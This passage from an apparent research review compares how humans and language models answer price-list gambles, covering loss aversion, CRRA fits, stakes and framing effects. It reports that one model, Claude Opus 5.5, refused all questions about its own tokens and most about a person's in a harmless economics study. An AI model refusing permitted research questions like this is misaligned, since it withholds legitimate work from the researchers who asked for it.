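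### Switching back and forth

Some people's answers have no single switch point. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 28 of the 212 people went back to the safer option after choosing the riskier one on their first list. Only 14 did so on their last list at the same stakes, so practice probably helped. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, examine more broadly how people learn their own risk preferences under different methods.

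Holt and Laury kept people who switched back and forth between the options and counted their safe choices as usual. Most of these people had a clear changeover with a few stray answers around it, and excluding them typically changed the average by less than 0.2 safe choices. Dean and Ortoleva discarded lists with more than one switch.

Clearer instructions can prevent much of the multiple switching. Bruner (2007), in *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, read people a script emphasising that only one decision would determine their earnings. In one format, 13.3% of people switched more than once without the script and 2.3% did with it. In a second format, the shares were 25.8% and 6.7%.

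Oprea's study and Goeree and García-Pola's study both allowed only one switch in each price list. This guarantees a usable answer from everyone but hides confusion. The incoherent answers in Oprea's data could be detected only because people had valued several related gambles.

Random answers also look risk-averse on average. If someone picks the switching row at random on each of Dean and Ortoleva's three gain lists, and the analyst drops lists without a switch, the person's EV-normalised score will average about 0.10, because most of the sure amounts are below the expected value. The mean human score in Twin-2K-500 was 0.12, so that mean alone can't rule out random answering, though it doesn't show that people answered at random.

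### How people treat losses

Oprea's subjects behaved as if losses counted 1.5 to nearly 2 times as much as gains, somewhat below Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25. They also gave up about $3 more in expected earnings to avoid mixed gambles than to avoid even-odds gambles with only gains or only losses. Dean and Ortoleva treat that gap as the behavioural sign of loss aversion, but it was just as large for mirrors ($3.22) as for gambles ($3.02).

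Careless answers could account for some of this loss aversion. In Dean and Ortoleva's list with an $8 loss, the possible gain runs from $7 to $20. A person who picks a switching row at random will, on average, first accept the gamble when the gain is $14. With linear utility, that gives a λ of 1.75, which looks like ordinary loss aversion.

Student samples may also have made loss aversion look more common than it is. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2022) measured attitudes to losses in representative samples of US adults. About half were loss-tolerant, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains, and many accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with higher cognitive ability, which is some evidence against the view that it is mainly a mistake. So a model with a λ of 2 resembles the typical participant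 in a classic experiment, but may be far more averse to losses than a typical US adult.

### Which problems carry over to models

Some of these faults come from the lists themselves and affect any respondent. A model that is given Holt and Laury's list chooses between lotteries over the same four amounts of money, so its safe choices can't separate utility curvature from probability weighting either. Random answers also produce the same spurious scores whenever the analyst forces them into a single switch point. Asking a model about each row many times, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, avoids this.

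Other faults depend on human circumstances. During a session, people's winnings change their wealth, and people get tired or learn, but a model that starts each question in a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the last one. Freeman and colleagues explain their list effect by the fact that people are paid for a random row, so their explanation doesn't apply to a model that earns nothing. A model may still answer differently when it sees a whole list, but for some other reason.

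It is less clear whether models make the mistakes that people made with mirrors. A model may be able to calculate the average of 100 boxes easily and still treat a riskless task as a gamble because the wording is similar. Mirrors are a useful test for this because the correct value is known and doesn't depend on the model's utility for money.

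## What price lists have found in models, and whether one coefficient fits

Jia, Yuan and colleagues were the first to give price lists to language models, in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024). To compare the models with people, they adapted lists that the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had used in Vietnam. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. All three came out risk-averse, with coefficients near the human average. Newer models and tests have given different results, which make it hard to believe that one coefficient can describe a model.

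### Three parameters from three lists

Jia and colleagues used two lists with only gains and one that included losses. Both options in a row were gambles. To interpret the answers, they assumed that the value of a gain x is x^(1−r) and that the weight on a probability p is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a),

where an exponent a below 1 means that the respondent overweights small probabilities. A model that switches after row n must value the first option more on row n and the second option more on row n + 1, which gives two inequalities per list. The two gain lists together narrow r and a to small intervals. Jia and colleagues took the midpoints, then used them with the third list to solve for the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Two switch points are only just enough to fix two unknowns, so almost nothing is left over that could show the formula to be wrong.

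Jia and colleagues ran each model 300 times and treated each run as a different person. The average r was 0.60 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.31 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.50 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, against 0.48 in a human sample. The runs varied much less than the people did. Claude 3 Opus had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.33 for the humans, and its lowest r was 0.305 against an average of 0.309, so nearly all its runs must have given the same answer.

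Giving a model a persona could change its coefficient more than switching to another model. When Jia and colleagues assigned the models random ages, sexes, education levels and other traits, GPT-4 Turbo's r fell from 0.60 to 0.26, while Gemini's rose from 0.50 to 0.75. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models, the demographic details of real survey participants in four cities and asked the models to predict each person's choices between lotteries. An r from this kind of study describes a model's guess about someone else, and the fitted CRRA coefficients for both models implied more risk aversion than the participants showed.

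In *LLM Economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo fitted utility functions to a wider range of models than Jia and colleagues did that year. They found that the models' behaviour was neither fully human-like nor fully rational, and that most of the models were inconsistent from one setting to another.

All of these models are now out of date. Jia and colleagues' formula, with their average parameters, predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would value an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 3.9 tokens, Gemini 1.0 Pro at 4.7 and Claude 3 Opus at 6.7. The current models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested on that gamble mostly value it at between 9 and 10 tokens when choosing for themselves. Some of the change is real, since OpenAI's full-size models went from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. But 7.57 is almost twice the 3.9 that the older coefficients imply for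 GPT-4 Turbo. Either these two models from the GPT-4 era differed greatly, or the coefficients do not carry over to a new gamble.

### Who gets the tokens

Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a person and for another AI. These are the certainty equivalents in tokens, when the expected value is 10:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
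| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount at the tie gets a value of 9.50, so most of the first column is compatible with risk neutrality. Four models show no reliable difference between beneficiaries. The other five are more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 has the largest gap, with r rising from 0.06 for itself to 0.27 for a person. Opus 5's r rises from 0.12 to 0.25.

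The instructions tell the model to estimate what the person would prefer, so Kimi K3 may have no strong attitude of its own and may simply predict that people are cautious, which is reasonable given the human evidence. It gives up 22% of the expected value when choosing for a person, somewhat more than the 15% that Farres and colleagues' participants gave up on average for an even chance.

Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 has no row in the table. It refused every question about its own tokens and 69% of the questions about a person's, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

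They then gave the tokens consequences. For an AI, the final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores it received, or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. The gamble stayed the same. Of 42 usable comparisons with the original questions, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Opus 5 shifted by 0.51 tokens when its own tokens meant processor cores and by 1.06 when they meant steering, but money made no reliable difference to its choices for a person, which were already cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to cores or steering, but shifted by 0.67 tokens when a person's money was at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the consequences.

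These shifts could reflect either risk aversion or a belief that the first few processor cores are more useful than later ones. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Most of the shifts are also smaller than one step of the list.

### Scenarios with a story

Opus 5 departed furthest from risk neutrality in the thirteen realistic scenarios, giving up more than 20% of the expected value in six of them. Most models stayed close to neutral in most scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only about a pension fund's investments.

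Opus 5's largest shift came in the scenario about how many decisions it may make without human review. The gamble is an even chance of 80 or 10 decisions out of every 100. In one reply, the model preferred a guaranteed 14, which implies an r of about 3 or more under CRRA. It explained, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake," which has little to do with uncertainty. CRRA assumes that more of the good is always better, so fitting it to a model without that preference makes the model look risk averse.

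The pension scenario shows that r has no fixed meaning until x is specified, even when the model brings up r itself. One fund returns a sure 5% a year for ten years, and the other has an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. In one reply, Opus 5 chose the sure return and justified it with a CRRA coefficient of about 5. In another, it chose the gamble and wrote that even a coefficient of 10 would leave the gamble worth about 5.9% a year. Both calculations can be correct because the replies used different quantities for x. Applying a coefficient of 5 to the fund's wealth after ten years makes the gamble worth about 3.7% a year. The 5.9% comes from applying a coefficient of 10 to the growth in a single year.

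### From $10 to $10 million

Varying the stakes is a cleaner test, because the gamble keeps its shape and CRRA implies an exact result. Mikaelson and colleagues offered six models a 50-50 gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. If CRRA applies to the payoffs, then at every stake each model should give up the same percentage of the expected value to avoid the risk. The table converts the approximate premiums at the lowest and highest stakes into CRRA coefficients.

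| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | r at $10 | r at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

An analyst who estimated r from Sonnet 5's answers at $10 would predict that the model values the largest gamble at $9 million, but its actual valuation is about $7.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol looks perfectly risk-neutral at $10, but it values the largest gamble at $800,000 less than the gamble's expected value.

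The other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, never departed from risk neutrality by more than 4% and showed no trend. CRRA predicts no trend, but this is weak support for it because a risk-neutral respondent fits every family of utility functions equally well. The result also may not hold outside this test. In a separate set of dollar gambles, with expected values from $4 to $200, Llama 4 Maverick was clearly risk-averse and became more so as the stakes rose. Qwen3-8B chose the sure amount in every row of the list when the gamble could pay nothing, so it gave no usable certainty equivalent.

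The wording of the stakes test may have helped these two models appear risk-neutral. The prompt states the gamble's expected value and asks for reasons before the answer, so a model only has to compare two numbers. Stating the expected value also makes the other four results more convincing, because a miscalculation can't explain why Sonnet 5 gives up more of that value as the amounts grow.

CARA fits even worse. A CARA agent that gives up 10% at $10 has an α of about 0.08 per dollar, so it would give up 42% at $100 and 49% at $1,000, close to the maximum of 50%. Sonnet 5's premium rises by only 14 percentage points as the stake grows a millionfold.

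For Sonnet 5, CRRA can match the premiums at the smallest and largest stakes if we assume that the model acts as if it had existing wealth, which would make small gambles less important. An r of 1.9 and existing wealth of $14 reproduce both premiums. But they also predict a premium of 21% at $100 and 24% at $1,000, with no further change up to $10 million, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise as the stakes grow. A more flexible utility function, like the one Holt and Laury fitted to people, can produce a slow rise but needs a second parameter.

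### Narrow and wide gambles

Extra parameters for the stake do not help with a second problem, which is how the models react to the distance between the payoffs. Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. A respondent who follows one should therefore be close to risk-neutral when the two payoffs are close together, with a u near 0.5, and further from it when they are far apart. Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar gambles include two with an expected value of $200, one paying $170 or $230 and the other $0 or $400:

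| Model | u, $170 or $230 | r | u, $0 or $400 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.471 | 0.8 | 0.431 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.463 | 1.0 | 0.413 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.362 | 3.8 | 0.308 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.346 | 4.3 | 0.342 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.193 | 11 | 0.162 | 0.62 |

For every model, the coefficient from the narrow gamble is at least four times the one from the wide gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol's two values come mostly from the list's step size. The model switches at the first sure amount below the expected value in both gambles, and the formula converts that small step into a larger r when the payoffs are close together. The step can't explain the results for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, whose certainty equivalents are well below the expected value.

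Kimi K3 behaves as if it gave the better payoff a weight of about 0.34 instead of 0.5, whatever the distance between the payoffs. Its behavior can be described equally well as accepting any sure amount at least a third of the way from the worse payoff to the better one. Either rule predicts its answers to both gambles, and no CRRA coefficient does. Neither rule holds exactly at an expected value of $4, where Kimi K3's u is about 0.39 or 0.40. Still, a position between the payoffs carries over from one gamble to the next much better than r does.

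### Three views about fitting a utility function

Buchanan and Foster are the most confident that models have preferences worth estimating. They tested twelve models that do not reason before answering, seven with open weights and five commercial. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, rather than working through a price list, and answered with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by an expected return, from 2% to 18%, and a standard deviation, from 10% to 55%. They showed each pair in both orders.

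They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. This is the average of the quadratic utility function x − βx². A positive β means risk aversion, and all twelve estimates were positive, from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The difference is large enough to matter to an investor. Suppose a portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and the standard deviation rises to 35%. To be equally satisfied, the Qwen model would need an average return of about 11.1%, and the Ministral model about 15.2%.

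Quadratic utility is an odd model of preferences for money because it eventually falls as returns rise. With a β of 0.011, it starts falling at returns of about 44%. It also implies that relative risk aversion rises with the payoff, so a good fit would not be evidence for CRRA. Buchanan and Foster use it as an approximation. For the open-weight models, it explains 89% to 98% of the variation in their measure of preference strength on portfolio pairs selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected pairs. The β estimates hardly change between the two sets, which suggests that they capture a real average tendency even where the formula leaves much of the variation unexplained.

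Buchanan and Foster argue that this tendency is a default preference that a model has before it reasons about a decision. They limit the claim to this kind of portfolio choice, and their own tests show that rewording the questions can shift the default.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, are more doubtful. They asked six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to choose between randomly generated lotteries, then fitted a long list of utility functions, including CRRA, CARA, quadratic utility and prospect theory. Instead of assuming that the best one was good enough, they checked how often it predicted the model's choices on new lotteries:

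| Model | Best-fitting family | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein–Zin | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CRRA | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRRA | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Epstein–Zin | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein–Zin | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAHA | 60% |

CRRA fit best for only two models, both from the Qwen family. The Epstein–Zin and SAHA families are more elaborate alternatives from economics and finance. The two models trained to follow instructions were the most predictable. The least predictable was a reasoning model, for which even the best formula did only slightly better than chance.

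Wang and colleagues conclude that some models do not follow any of these utility functions, and they criticise earlier studies for interpreting fitted parameters without checking the fit. The criticism is fair, but their accuracy figures combine errors from a wrong utility function with randomness in the model's choices. If a model picks its preferred option only 60% of the time, even the right function will predict only 60% of its choices. Repeating the same questions would show how consistent the model's answers are, and so how much of the prediction error a better function could remove.

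In the same study, when the prompt was neutral, all six models scored as having average risk tolerance on a standard questionnaire that financial planners use. This coarser measure showed none of the differences in the table.

Mikaelson and colleagues fit no utility function, and they cite both of these studies among their reasons, although Buchanan and Foster think one is worth estimating. They disagree partly about what the coefficient is for. β can usefully summarise how a model chooses between portfolios of a certain kind, just as r can summarise one price list. Problems arise when someone applies either coefficient to a new stake, spread or beneficiary, and on that question Mikaelson and colleagues have the better evidence. Their own data show three separate ways to change r for the same model.

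### More human or closer to neutral

Studies also disagree about whether models become more risk-averse as they advance. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, find that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, even as their answers about facts and probabilities become more rational. Since most people are risk-averse, this suggests that more advanced models should be too. But Mikaelson and colleagues find that in six of the seven model families they compared, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often than its predecessor.

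The age of the models explains some of the difference between studies. Buchanan and Foster's sample has many small or older models and nothing from OpenAI after GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the highest β of the five commercial models and was also very risk-averse in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, with an average u of 0.17. Qwen3-8B, the only other model that clearly appears in both studies, had the lowest β of all twelve models and an average u that Mikaelson and colleagues could not distinguish from neutral. GPT-4o was therefore more cautious than Qwen3-8B on both tasks, though this compares only two models.

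Age can't be the whole explanation, because a single new model can look risk-neutral or risk-averse depending on the task. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both neutral with tokens, but Sonnet 5 gives up nearly a quarter of the expected value at $10 million, and GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly cautious with a pension fund. The wording of Buchanan and Foster's question may also encourage caution, because it gives only two facts about each portfolio and one is the standard deviation, which a risk-neutral model would have to ignore.

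The two trends may also be less opposed than they seem. In the stakes test, only the four frontier models became more cautious as the amounts grew, as Holt and Laury's subjects did with real money. On that measure the more advanced models behave more like people, even though two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are close to risk-neutral when the amounts are small. If a study uses only small gambles, models will appear to be moving towards neutrality, but varying the stakes could show them becoming more like people. Separating the effects of task and generation would require giving old and new models from the same families both the portfolio questions and the price lists, at several stakes.

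## Losses and mixed gambles put to models

Most of the results so far come from gambles that can't lose money. Losses are informative because they separate respondents who look alike over gains. Suppose a respondent values an even chance of $6 or nothing, then the mirror image of that gamble, an even chance of losing $6 or nothing, and finally says what prize would justify an even chance of losing $8. Three kinds of respondent would answer as follows:

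| Respondent | CE, $6 or $0 | Score | CE, −$6 or $0 | Score | Prize needed to risk $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximiser | $3.00 | 0 | −$3.00 | 0 | $8.00 |
| Prospect theory | $2.24 | 0.25 | −$2.45 | −0.18 | $21.93 |
| Concave utility throughout | $2.78 | 0.07 | −$3.22 | 0.07 | $13.54 |

The prospect-theory respondent has Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, including a probability-weighting exponent of 0.69 for losses, and is risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. The respondent in the last row has CARA utility with α = 0.05 per dollar and is risk-averse over both. Its risk premium is 22 cents for both the gain and loss gambles, because the loss gamble is the gain gamble with both payoffs reduced by $6. It also needs a large prize to risk $8, although its utility has no kink at zero. An analyst who had only the mixed gamble and assumed linear utility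 would estimate its λ as 1.69.

### Which pattern models show

The nearest thing to a full set of mirrored lists comes from Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. They gave GPT-4o 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 28 with gains and the same 28 with losses. Instead of using a list, they asked the model to reason step by step and state its certainty equivalent. These are the median answers for some of the even-odds gambles:

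| Gamble | EV | Students in 1992 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $50 | $36 | $50 |
| −$100 or $0 | −$50 | −$42 | −$50 |
| $200 or $0 | $100 | $76 | $100 |
| −$200 or $0 | −$100 | −$89 | −$100 |

The students were risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. GPT-4o's median answer equaled the expected value for 54 of the 56 gambles. However, asking a model to reason before stating a price encourages it to calculate, so the result may not carry over to quick choices.

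Chen, Domingo and Hayes, in *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, had GPT-4o choose between a sure amount and a gamble, and found something closer to the human pattern. In each of their 380 problems, the sure amount was between −$10 and $10 and equalled the gamble's expected value. GPT-4o strongly preferred the sure amount for gains under two of three wordings, and it gambled more often when the amounts were losses. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Because both options in the second study always have the same expected value, a model that values gambles at or very near their expected value can still strongly favor the sure amount for gains and the gamble for losses.

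Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked nine models to accept or reject each of seven sure amounts in place of a gamble. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyse. Both were less risk-averse over gains than people are. Over losses, GPT-4 was risk-averse and GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking, though GPT-4 Turbo's answers were less reliable there and sometimes contradicted its stated strategy.

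Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen-2.5-32B on gambles with amounts from 20 to 200. They estimated certainty equivalents from repeated choices, then fitted prospect theory to them. The exponent of the value function was 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, and the fit showed some distortion of probabilities for losses but none for gains. These estimates imply that the model values an even chance of winning $100 or nothing at about $52, and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing at about −$46. Both values indicate slight risk seeking, a combination that none of the three respondents in the first table would show.

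Random answers can also produce the human pattern. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares four OpenAI models on 30 gain, 30 loss and 30 mixed trials. An expected-value maximiser would gamble on 75% of the gain trials, 25% of the loss trials and 65% of the mixed trials. A model that picked at random would gamble on half of each, so it would look risk-averse over gains, risk-seeking over losses and averse to mixed gambles. GPT-4.1 gambled most often on the loss trials, followed by GPT-4o and then GPT-4. We can't tell from that order alone whether the newer models are more risk-seeking over losses or closer to risk-neutral, which they could be if the older models gambled on less than 25% of the loss trials.

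In the most recent study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models 90 even-odds choices each in June 2026, repeated for 30 simulated participants, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. A third of the choices involved only gains, a third only losses, and a third were mixed gambles against a guaranteed £0. Five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) gambled on at least 94% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and on no more than 10% of those where it had the lower. These five are close to expected-value maximisers, although the percentages combine all three kinds of trial and could hide small premiums of opposite sign for gains and losses.

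No one seems to have published mirrored certainty-equivalent lists for the frontier models of late 2026. Mikaelson and colleagues have the most detailed lists for those models, but their token and dollar gambles involve only gains. They acknowledge that framing affects people's loss aversion, and they expect similar effects in models. Mirroring their token list would take only another 550 answers per model.

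### Estimates of loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg also estimated λ from the mixed gambles, with one exponent for the value of gains and another for the value of losses. The last column of this table converts their estimates into the approximate gain each model would need to accept an even chance of losing £10:

| Model | Gain exponent | Loss exponent | λ | Gain needed to risk £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
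| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.59 | £14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.19 | £10.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.88 | £4.50 |

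Seven of the nine models need between £10.10 and £11.20, which indicates very little loss aversion. The other two made choices that are hard to explain with any preference. Llama 4 Maverick gambled on 32% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value and on 23% when it had the lower, and no utility function fitted its choices well. GPT-4o mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Without these two, the range of λ shrinks from 0.88–1.59 to 1.03–1.19.

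The models also rank differently in the last two columns. Grok 4.3 has a higher λ than Llama 3.1 70B but needs a smaller gain. λ compares utilities, and when the value function is as flat as Llama's, a little more utility requires a lot more money. If gains and losses have the same exponent a, the gain must be λ^(1/a) times the loss. A λ of 1.03 therefore means a gain about 3% larger than the loss when a is 1, but about 14% larger when a is 0.22.

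The λ of 1.54 that Corazzini and colleagues report for Qwen-2.5-32B is even harder to interpret. They take it to mean that a gain must be about 1.5 times the loss for the model to break even, but their parameters imply that the model would risk $20 for a prize of about $20, and $200 for a prize of $152. When gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the unit of money, so the factor of 1.5 holds roughly for a loss of $1, which is far below any amount they tested.

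The number of mixed gambles used in that estimate is also unclear. Corazzini and colleagues combined seven amounts with four probabilities for gains, four for losses and one for mixed gambles. That makes 63 combinations, but they report 56, the total without any mixed gambles.

With either a male or a female persona, the model's λ fell to exactly 0.80 and its loss exponent was exactly 0.60. Taken literally, these estimates mean the model would risk $20 to win about $4. Because the values are so round and are identical for both personas, they look more like limits or starting values in the fitting program than like preferences.

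Two other studies put λ near 1. Hartley and colleagues had GPT-4o price mixed gambles sampled from a large collection of human choice problems, and could not distinguish λ from 1. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models to accept or reject even-odds gambles that paired every gain from $5 to $14 with every loss in the same range. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had a λ of about 1. For several models that answered without reasoning, the fit implied that larger losses made the gamble more attractive, which Tak and colleagues treat as a failure to understand the task.

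### Why the estimates are hard to compare

An estimate of λ can come from data that contain no information about it. Suppose a model chooses between a sure loss of s and an even chance of losing L, and let μ measure how strongly its choices follow value. The softmax formula gives

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μλ[v(s) − ½v(L)])).

Only the product μλ appears, so a model that weighs losses heavily and one that chooses more consistently look the same. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) makes the same point about its own fits to gambles with only losses. Adding gain-only trials doesn't solve the problem, because if the analyst assumes one μ for all trials, a model that is more consistent over losses than over gains will appear to have a higher λ. This is why Marks and Vollberg used only the mixed gambles for the estimates in the table. When they fitted all the trials with a single exponent, Kimi K2.5's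 λ went from 1.05 to 1.07.

Certainty equivalents have a similar problem, because λ cancels out of the price of a gamble with only losses. Hartley and colleagues suspect that this happened to Ross and colleagues, whose estimates of λ were much less precise than their other estimates. Ross and colleagues describe their gambles as including mixed ones, but they used 56, the same number as in the set without mixed gambles. The mistake can be hard to notice. If the data can't change λ, a fitting program that starts from the human median of 2.25, as Hartley and colleagues' does, may return a human-like value regardless of the model's answers.

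Even studies that use mixed gambles define λ differently. Tak and colleagues use the slope of the line that separates accepted from rejected gambles. If a model accepts whenever the gain exceeds the loss by at least $3, that slope is 1, so λ is 1, indicating no loss aversion. But on a list with an $8 loss, the same model would switch at a gain of $11, and dividing the gain by the loss would give a λ of about 1.4. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which studies how models copy human loss aversion described to them, fixes the gain at $6 and varies the loss. If a model accepts a loss of $4 but rejects one of $5, λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

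*Behavioral Economics of AI* relies on one question, whether to accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If utility is linear, a refusal implies that λ is at least 1.1, and an acceptance implies that it is at most 1.1. Neither answer shows how far λ is from 1.1. A refusal could also come from risk aversion alone, as it would for the CARA agent in the first table.

Ties in expected value also affect estimates from mixed gambles. In a second experiment by Marks and Vollberg, models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. In three of the six sets of results, the models chose the option with the higher expected value whenever there was one, and never bought when the gain equalled the loss. The fit gave a λ of 1.106 each time, but any value slightly above 1 would reproduce the same choices. Marks and Vollberg warn readers not to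 interpret that number.

They also asked models how good or bad each outcome would feel, one outcome at a time. Eight of the nine models generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but losses of the same size about halfway to the bottom. A λ estimated from this model's ratings would be well below 1, although its choices show slight loss aversion.

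### Minus signs and words for losing

In a text prompt, a single character or word may be all that marks an amount as a loss. Chen and colleagues described the same outcome as "-$10 with certainty", as a sure loss of $10, and as a bucket of tickets each marked -$10. The models' risk preferences varied with the wording, more so for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4o.

Ross and colleagues' prompt explains in one sentence that negative dollar values are losses, and after that only the minus signs mark them. Hartley and colleagues tried this format on GPT-4o and found that the model often misjudged the size of the losses. Some of its certainty equivalents were positive for gambles that could only lose money, which implies that it would turn down a small sure gain to take such a gamble.

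A model that ignores minus signs can produce a more believable error. Suppose it values an even chance of $6 or nothing at $2.50. It will treat the loss list as if it were the gain list and switch at the same row, so the analyst will record a certainty equivalent of −$2.50. That is above the expected value of −$3, so the model will look risk-seeking over losses as well as risk-averse over gains, as prospect theory predicts. The direction of the switch reveals the mistake, because the model rejects small sure losses and accepts large ones, while a respondent who understands the list does the opposite. Ross and colleagues' consistency test would catch this error because it requires every accepted amount to be higher than every rejected one, but counting switches would miss it.

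Asking for a price creates another ambiguity. "The lowest amount you would accept" is clear enough for gains, but for losses it could mean −$3, the lowest number, or $0, the smallest loss. Under the second reading, a model will answer $0 to avoid an even chance of losing $6 and score −1, the most risk-seeking score possible. Hartley and colleagues therefore ask for the "least positive" amount when the expected value is positive and the "most negative" amount when it is negative.

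Even when the wording is clear, it is uncertain what starting point a model measures a loss from. A person can compare a loss with the money she has, but a model has no money unless the prompt supplies it. Telling a model that it owns something may not help either. People usually want more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but every model that Tak and colleagues tested gave a lower price for selling than for buying. For small items such as a mug, Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price averaged $7.89.

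An experimenter could give the model a starting balance of $6 and then offer the gamble that loses $6 or nothing. The final amounts would be $0 or $6, as in the gain list. A model that considers only final amounts should treat the two lists identically, while one that reacts to losses as people do should become more willing to gamble.

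## Asking the same question in different ways

An experimenter can redescribe a choice by giving a model $6 and then offering it a gamble in which it could lose the money. The experimenter can also put the gamble first or second, ask about all the sure amounts together or one at a time, or write "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance". None of this changes the payoffs or the odds, so a respondent with a stable risk preference should keep the same certainty equivalent.

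### Rewording the token gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with their gamble of 20 tokens or nothing. As psychologists do with questionnaires, they measured how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same and how far the certainty equivalent moves when the prompt changes.

Some changes did not affect the gamble's wording. The model answered by multiple choice, in free text or in JSON, a structured data format. Either the sure amount or the gamble came first, and the eleven sure amounts appeared either in one conversation or in separate ones. Some models also answered both with and without written reasoning.

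Mikaelson and colleagues then tried rewording the prompt and adding sentences to it. They report 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, but their appendix lists 30 of each, not counting the original prompt. The rewordings give the probabilities as decimals or frequencies, put the options in a table, or rewrite the instructions in the style of a contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. The added sentences include "It is a Tuesday" and "My financial advisor will review your answer."

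A few of these changes are relevant to the choice. One added sentence says that tokens convert to compute credits, which gives the model a reason to value them differently. Two rewordings tell the model to maximise its tokens, which is close to an instruction to be risk-neutral. A model that responds to these changes may just be following the prompt.

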